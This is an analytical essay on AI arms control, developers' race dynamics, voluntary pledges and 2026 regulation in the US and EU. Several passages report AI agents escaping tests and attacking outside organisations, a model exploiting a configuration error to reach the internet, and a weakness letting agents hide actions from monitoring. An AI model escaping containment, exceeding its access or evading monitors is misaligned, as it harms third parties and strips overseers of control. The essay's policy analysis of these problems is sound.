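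Inspections for biological weapons might not have helped much. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small weapons laboratory can look like many other laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of inspections because it said they would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Similar objections now come up in discussions of AI.

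### What inspectors could count at AI developers

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the 2025 collection from Perry World House, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine them closely to tell them apart. AI is also used across much of the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because its uses are narrower. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, while an inspector of a large AI model might have to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using it.

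They conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail, and that states should instead try to keep military AI recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would, for example, require military systems to use distinct hardware or carry technical markers. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and avoid being excluded from profitable markets.

Their objection is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI but allows civilian AI. A limit on the size of every training run, the long computation that produces a new model, wouldn't require anyone to distinguish military from civilian use. Members of the ozone treaty didn't have to distinguish military refrigerators from civilian ones either. But such a limit would also hold back medical and commercial models, which makes it deeper in Downs and colleagues' sense and more tempting to break. Inspectors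 would still have to look inside data centres full of trade secrets.

Most of what they could count is large and physical:

| What inspectors count | What it tells them | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The most computing that a developer could do | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are doing |
| Electricity and cooling | Whether a large data centre exists and how hard it is running | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
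| Training runs | How much computing went into each model | Runs elsewhere, and improvements in method |

Chips look like the best thing for inspectors to count. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start there, much as the IAEA starts with uranium. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. One with 5,000 chips uses only about as much power as a large factory and would be far easier to hide.

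A small hidden site would train a model slowly, which gives inspectors time to find it. Suppose a leading model takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train, or 10 million chip-days. A secret site with 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, so inspectors who could find it within a year would have ample time. But if researchers found a method that needed only a tenth of the computing, the site would finish in 200 days, and inspectors who took a year would be too late. Limits on uranium don't have this problem, because better software doesn't cut the amount a bomb needs tenfold. A treaty based on chip counts would therefore have to lower its limits over time or restrict research into better methods, and research gives inspectors far less to count.

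Knowing how many chips a company owns also doesn't show how it uses them. Under the naval treaties between the world wars, governments could similarly count one another's warships but had trouble weighing them. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced, and that the United States missed most Japanese violations. Even when American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics made it hard for them to respond.

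The tanker rules suggest a way round this. Requiring companies to "train models safely" would be like limiting discharges, because violations happen out of sight and take an expert to recognise. A ban on operating large data centres without monitoring devices on their chips would be closer to the ballast tank rule, since an inspector could see whether the devices were there and a government could switch off the power until they were. Some designs would record how much computing a chip had done without revealing the model, which would partly answer Vaynman and Volpe's objection about secrets.

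Shipyards already knew how to build a separate ballast tank for tankers, and a captain could not easily fake one. Monitoring devices for AI, by contrast, would have to withstand attacks by governments with strong reasons to defeat them, and none has yet faced that test under a treaty. Millions of chips without such devices are also already in use. The tanker rules set an easier standard for older ships, but exempting old chips would leave a large gap because they can do forbidden work as well as permitted work.

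Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs towards AGI to be fairly visible, because companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to announce their successes. This visibility would help inspectors only while announcing a success is profitable. A company that had broken a treaty's limit on development would have good reason to hide it.

Staff might reveal a secret programme that their government is hiding. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and described what his institute was really doing. A secret AI project would also need skilled people, some of whom might object to it, and protecting those who report violations costs far less than monitoring millions of chips. But Pasechnik came forward 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and a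 secret AI project could be finished within two years.

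## What developers say they fear and want

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies asked the US government, in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request was much like the hockey players' secret votes for compulsory helmets. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

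The signers didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, but wanted the option of one later with a third party's support. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers said no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

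A copy of the list from 28 July, the day the letter came out, has 1,134 signers. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) counts 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, so few can have come from Musk's xAI or the Chinese developers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also supported the effort as a company, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, though it said the need would arise "at some point in the future".

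The letter is good evidence that many people at four competing companies share a worry. It can't show how common the worry is, because nobody counted the employees who chose not to sign.

It also leaves open whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. A company that slows down alone risks defeat in either game, since racing is the best response to racing in both in RAND's table. Axios calls the race a classic prisoner's dilemma because of that risk, but the risk doesn't distinguish the two games. They differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals were holding back, and the signers didn't say what they would do.

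### Offers to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei moved from asking for the tools to asking for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

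Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he committed Anthropic to take only one step alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on speed would require other companies to join, and later other governments. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he prefers regulation of all the leading US companies because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

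His main rivals replied within two days, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman agreed about the pace and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk wrote "Dario is right", a statement that doesn't commit xAI to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman added the next day that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements for leading developers, but that companies needn't wait for a law before starting.

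None of these men offered to slow down unilaterally, except for pauses of a few weeks. Some companies have made conditional offers. Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic made a similar pledge in June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses that pledge, arguing that Anthropic will never have to keep it because at least one rival will always refuse.

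OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest to an offer to stop racing unilaterally. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). If OpenAI means this, it would rather come second to a careful rival than race it, though OpenAI itself decides which rivals are careful enough.

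A developer's request for binding rules reveals little about whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because in both games each side would welcome a rule that bound both. A developer that refuses to stop alone may still be sincere about its fears, since stopping alone would leave it worse off in either game. An offer to slow down if rivals do is more informative, but only if someone can check whether the developer keeps it after its rivals have slowed down.

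### How much restraint do they want?

A developer may prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still prefer the race to a complete stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

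Only the first of these reasons depends on what others do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei wouldn't. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei is in a deadlock over stopping, because he prefers continued development to a joint stop. A joint slowdown could still be a coordination game for him.

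On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company could accept such a limit and still race other developers to reach it.

Some people who share the fear want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing down a little while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when you need to stop the car. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that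 it is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced anyway, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys reach people who wouldn't sign a letter, but their questions rarely distinguish slowing down alone from slowing down alongside rivals. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 93 per cent agreed that "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". A respondent could agree and still think that no present system was dangerous enough to justify a pause, or that a company should continue if its rivals did.

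In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

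A 5 per cent risk of disaster makes the race a coordination game only if the disaster would be bad enough. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a developer that put the risk at 5 per cent would stop alongside its rival only if it thought disaster would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good.

Some people inside the companies give higher numbers. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI's builders sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, agreed with him and put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years. But Hubinger works on the ways AI might go wrong, so his estimate may not be typical of his colleagues, let alone of the executives who decide how fast to develop AI.

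### Could a few executives arrange a pause?

In April 2026, Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned whether coordination is as hard as people assume. Her post, *An easy coordination problem*, is about Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who are rich, clever and well connected. One of them was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She thinks that if the four agreed to pause, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check one another's compliance. She wonders whether anyone has tried to persuade China's leader. She doesn't think the four are trying as hard as they could.

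By the middle of September, all four had publicly supported slower progress. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, reached the same conclusion as Grace, but with less sympathy. The Indian Express quotes him telling the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. He likens their demand for regulation first to blackmail.

American law makes this harder than Grace and Sacks suggest. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction of output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government could remove this obstacle by permitting the agreement, without threatening anyone. Altman doesn't think companies need an exemption before they begin, but some safety work is legally much simpler than an agreed limit on speed.

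Commenters on Grace's post offer other explanations. One is that most of these executives get their power from investors and staff, who may withdraw their support if progress stops. Musk owns more of his company, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI.

Executives whose power depends on investors may have a conflict of interest over a pause, depending on when those investors would leave. If investors would move their money only to a faster rival, a pause that covered every rival would protect the executive. If they would leave any AI company that stopped growing, even a joint pause would hurt the executive. In RAND's coordination game, a developer's payoff is 6 if everyone holds back, 4 if it races alone and 2 if everyone races. If holding back reduces an executive's payoff by more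 than 2 through lost support, even when everyone does it, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is more than 4, the executive prefers everyone racing to everyone holding back.

Altman has delayed one source of this pressure, though OpenAI still has private investors to satisfy. He said in September that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, and called doing so "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

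### Developers who trust only themselves

Another explanation is that each executive trusts only himself to build AI safely. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has accused Amodei of thinking this and wanting to control the industry. Amodei called the accusation an "outrageous lie". In his second essay, Amodei does write that Anthropic can raise other companies' standards more effectively when it leads, and he admits that its being ahead also speeds up the field.

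Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of such distrust. A developer values winning safely at 10, a rival winning safely at 0 and a disaster at −50. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence itself and a 50 per cent chance if its rival does. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

| The developer's expected payoff | If it distrusts its rival (50% risk) | If it trusts its rival as much as itself (10% risk) |
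|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | −10.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival builds | −25 | −5 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in both columns, because the developer gains by building alone after its rival has stopped. Ending joint racing takes an expected penalty of 14.5 if the developer distrusts its rival and only 4.5 if it doesn't. Greater fear of a shared disaster never raised that penalty in RAND's table, but it does here because the developer fears its rival's AI more than its own. A regulator's penalties would therefore be more effective if inspectors could show that the rival was equally careful.

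Governments can think the same way about each other. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". If he means it, the US government doesn't share the developers' fear, and agreement among the developers' executives wouldn't make the race between states a coordination game.

The newspaper also applies Roussel and colleagues' model to Amodei's first essay, in which he wants the United States to slow down while chip controls widen its lead over China. It treats his plan as the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the model, that case ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid.

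### If the fear is exaggerated

The least charitable explanation is that developers don't believe their own warnings. Huang suggests AI companies stress security problems because they plan to sell security products. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, sees a cartel that wants to write the rules for everyone else.

Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in that position would gain from a freeze at present levels whether or not its leaders were afraid. The request is therefore weak evidence of fear, though self-interest doesn't rule the fear out.

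The possible explanations lead to different games, and so to different tasks for an enforcer:

| If this is true | A joint slowdown is | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fear disaster and would slow down if their rivals did | A coordination game | Assurance that rivals are slowing down |
| Investors would punish only a company that slowed down alone | A coordination game | A common starting date and permission to agree |
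| Investors would punish a slowdown by everyone | A prisoner's dilemma or, if the loss is large, a deadlock | Penalties for racing, or rewards that replace lost support |
| Each developer trusts only itself | A prisoner's dilemma in the example above | Penalties, and evidence that rivals are careful |
| Developers privately think the risk is small | A prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock | Penalties, or evidence that the risk is larger |

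Different rows may be true of different companies, and a single developer in one of the last three can keep the others racing.

### What public statements can prove

A statement is stronger evidence of belief when someone who didn't believe it would have a lot to lose by making it. A developer risks little by telling rivals that AI is dangerous, and gains if they listen. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincere fear, because he gave up his job. The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously got no public credit for it, but they also took little risk.

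Tech Trenches reports that in October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a document that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month. The company also listed falling behind competitors as a business risk. False statements in such a document can lead to legal trouble, so the blog's author believes that Anthropic did delay something. On 30 November, Amodei publicly presented the delay as a safety measure. The shares rose by about 7 per cent that day. Index funds had to buy them, which may explain part of the rise, but there was no sign that investors thought the delay would seriously harm the business.

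Political pressure makes developers' statements harder to interpret. It takes some courage for an executive to warn of disaster when the president calls the fear a hoax. But Nolan reports that the president's government had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. Companies facing such unpredictable decisions may ask for clear rules simply to know what to expect.

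Some developers may want someone else to stop them. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo recalls telling a reporter that some people in Silicon Valley "want to be stopped by an external force" because they feel they can't stop on their own. Her account is second-hand, and she gives no names or numbers.

A company could give stronger evidence that it doesn't prefer the race by signing a binding agreement that takes effect only once named rivals have signed too. If it privately preferred the race, it would risk being bound by the agreement, because the rivals might sign. Its signature still wouldn't show that it would keep the agreement without penalties, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also gains from a rule that binds everyone. A regulator that can't tell which game developers are in would do best to prepare for the prisoner's dilemma, since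 in RAND's table the same penalty ends joint racing in both games.

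## What laws and pledges have changed at AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, but it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a long lead can slow down and still expect to finish first, so the new policy keeps the pause for cases where it would least weaken Anthropic's competitive position.

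No outside body enforced Anthropic's old promise, and the company could withdraw it at any time. It did, which fits RAND's table, where a developer never gains by holding back while its rival races.

OpenAI and Google also make their safety commitments partly conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

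Clauses like these could in principle deter a developer from dropping its safeguards, because doing so would release everyone else. The threat of retaliation protects spy satellites in the same way. But suppose five developers each keep a burdensome safeguard only while all the others do. If one careless company drops it, the other four will too. If each developer instead tolerates one defector, the rest will keep the safeguard after the first defection but drop it after the second. The clauses also don't oblige a company to tighten its safeguards when a rival tightens first.

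### Evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Holland & Knight describe a plan in which an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, would get ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to internal systems, training and safety practices. The pledges are voluntary, so the companies still decide what to do about anything the evaluators find.

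An earlier trial suggests what such access can achieve. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They had found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified this. So outsiders changed something at OpenAI without threatening it. But OpenAI gains nothing from agents that evade its monitors, and talking a company out of a training run it wanted would be much harder.

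On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding".

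The signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date.

A common date can help people out of a bad equilibrium, as it did in Brandts and Cooper's experiment. The accord's dates are for audits, though, and a company can pass an audit while racing as fast as before. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company picks its own auditor, strict auditors may lose clients to lenient ones. As a remedy, Bova and colleagues propose a payment that careless regulators must return, which requires a government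 to check the regulators' work.

The accord might still have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertised its compliance but had never hired an auditor could face a lawsuit. Anthropic also now has public shareholders, who could sue if it misled them.

### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California has made some pledges compulsory. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

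New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under California's SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework and can weaken it later if it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to follow fully.

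Developers have responded to SB 53 by publishing accounts of how they comply with it. Most of the leading developers had already published safety frameworks, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the law isn't the reason those frameworks exist. It did add a legal risk for companies that ignore their frameworks.

There is no equivalent federal law. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Both senators are Democrats, and their party won both chambers of Congress in November. But bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so they would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

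### The European Union's first four months

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European Commission could not investigate or fine these developers until 2 August 2026. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the models' training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

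The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer that did its risk assessments quickly could comply with the Act and keep racing. In the payoff table, the Act adds a penalty for carelessness, which slows a race only by the time the precautions take.

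Companies' clearest response before enforcement began was to sign a code of practice, which gives them an accepted way to show that they comply. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers apply to Meta too.

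The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) More than 30 companies had to explain why they hadn't published summaries of their training material. In a second set of questions, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

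The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the incidents on 14 October, and the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

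That is a problem for any expected penalty, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, such as those about test results and the amount of computing used. The AI Office does have an anonymous channel for developers' staff who want to report a danger, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

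It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. A court may eventually have to decide. The most dangerous model in a race might be one that a company uses only to build its successor, and on the official's reading the Act would apply to that model only after something had gone wrong.

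By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected it to open them against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

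So the visible effects of the Commission's new powers are mostly answers to its questions. Four months is a short time for a regulator, but the delay could matter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has a reason to hesitate. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In Basu's game, an enforcer doesn't act if it would lose too much by doing so, and developers can predict this.

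### A fine compared with losing a market

According to reports in September 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $70 billion a year and was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The company hasn't confirmed the revenue figure. A fine of 3 per cent of that revenue would be $2.1 billion, or 0.15 per cent of the valuation. If breaking the rules raised OpenAI's expected value by more than that, the company would profit even if it were certain to be fined. If the chance of a fine were one in four, a gain of 0.04 per cent would be enough. For comparison, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent in a single day in November.

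The Act bases the maximum fine on revenue in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1 per cent of its current revenue.

The American penalties are far smaller. This table shows how long a company with revenue of $70 billion a year would take to earn each one:

| Rule | Largest penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly revenue | 11 days |
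| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million for a repeated violation | 23 minutes |
| Schatz and Warner's bill, not yet law | $250,000 per violation per day | 2 minutes for each day |
| White House accord | None | – |

Suppose that a fifth of OpenAI's revenue comes from the EU (an invented figure). If the Commission shut it out of that market, OpenAI would lose $14 billion a year, and after 55 days its losses would exceed the largest fine. If its valuation fell in proportion to its sales, permanent exclusion would reduce it by $280 billion, more than 130 times the fine. Even if the exclusion were temporary, customers who moved to Google or Anthropic might not come back.

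Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam makes a similar point in Help Net Security's article. He expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

The Commission may be less willing to exclude a model than to fine its developer, because exclusion would also hurt the European businesses that use the model and would anger Washington more. But exclusion can be the stronger deterrent even if it is much less likely than a fine. A 7.5 per cent chance of a year's exclusion costing $14 billion deters as much as a 50 per cent chance of a $2.1 billion fine.

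Even this power is weak against a developer that expects AGI to be worth far more than its current sales. It could give up its European customers for a year or two and keep training its models. The threat works better on a company that needs this year's revenue to pay for next year's computers.

### Pauses that no regulator ordered

The largest changes in AI companies' conduct came in the summer of 2026, and no regulator ordered them. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also paused work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its other development. In August, it said the training pause had lasted two weeks.

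The second pause was shorter but broader. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted.

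Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Fear of the AI models explains the timing of OpenAI's pause well. OpenAI stopped soon after it lost control of something, looked for the cause and restarted once it thought it had fixed the problem. This doesn't contradict RAND's model, which assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. OpenAI's pause removed a danger that OpenAI was creating, whatever Google or Anthropic did.

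Concern about liability would have led to much the same behaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A second break-in would also be harder to excuse than the first, because the company now knew what could happen. Lawyers worried about damages and engineers worried about another escape would both have advised OpenAI to stop until it had secured its systems, so we can't tell from the pauses which concern led it to stop.

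Concern for its reputation may have affected how OpenAI presented the second pause. It disclosed the pause within about a week, but took three weeks to disclose that training had resumed, announcing it on 23 October. A company that wanted credit for caution would do this, though OpenAI may have been waiting until its security report was ready.

It is harder to argue that the companies paused mainly because they expected regulation. The Commission's questions about the incidents came in October or later, so they can't have caused a pause that ended on 1 October. Its August questions about security came before the second pause and could have contributed to it. Both companies had also long known that the Commission's new powers would begin on 2 August. But if those powers had been the main reason, developers would be expected to have slowed down as the date approached, even if their agents hadn't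 just attacked someone. Instead, they paused after the incidents. Regulation may have had a less direct influence, since a company that expects questions from the Commission has more reason to investigate thoroughly and keep records.

All these pauses were short compared with the slowdown Amodei has in mind. OpenAI's second pause lasted about a quarter of the six weeks he calls "very substantial". Anthropic later came closer to six weeks when it postponed training a new model by more than a month. A developer that pauses for 11 days to repair its security may still refuse to stop for a year while rivals catch up.

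Governments can also impose delays of this length. The US government suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks in 2026 and held up the full release of one of OpenAI's. Neither company had to stop training new models, but these interventions are the best recent evidence that a leading developer will hold back a product when its own government insists.

### When slowing down together may be illegal

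A company can pause for 11 days without its rivals' help, but for a longer pause it would want their agreement, which might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

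The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks rivals may lawfully test models together or share information about threats under the rule of reason, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). The firm considers the rule a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation, because a deal among rivals to produce less is close to the core of what competition law forbids.

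A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good and that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

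The law penalises companies for agreeing to slow down, though they may slow down at the same time if each decides on its own. In a coordination game, an agreement is what the companies most need, because it is the obvious way to learn that the others will hold back. In RAND's table with a shared risk cost of 4, moving from joint racing to joint restraint raises each side's payoff from 2 to 6. If agreeing brought an expected penalty of more than 4, they would do better to keep racing. The penalty could be large, because people harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses.

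On 18 September, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The users claim that the companies made their subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow AI down. They say that Amodei offered the agreement in his essay of 12 September and that his rivals accepted it in public messages the same day.

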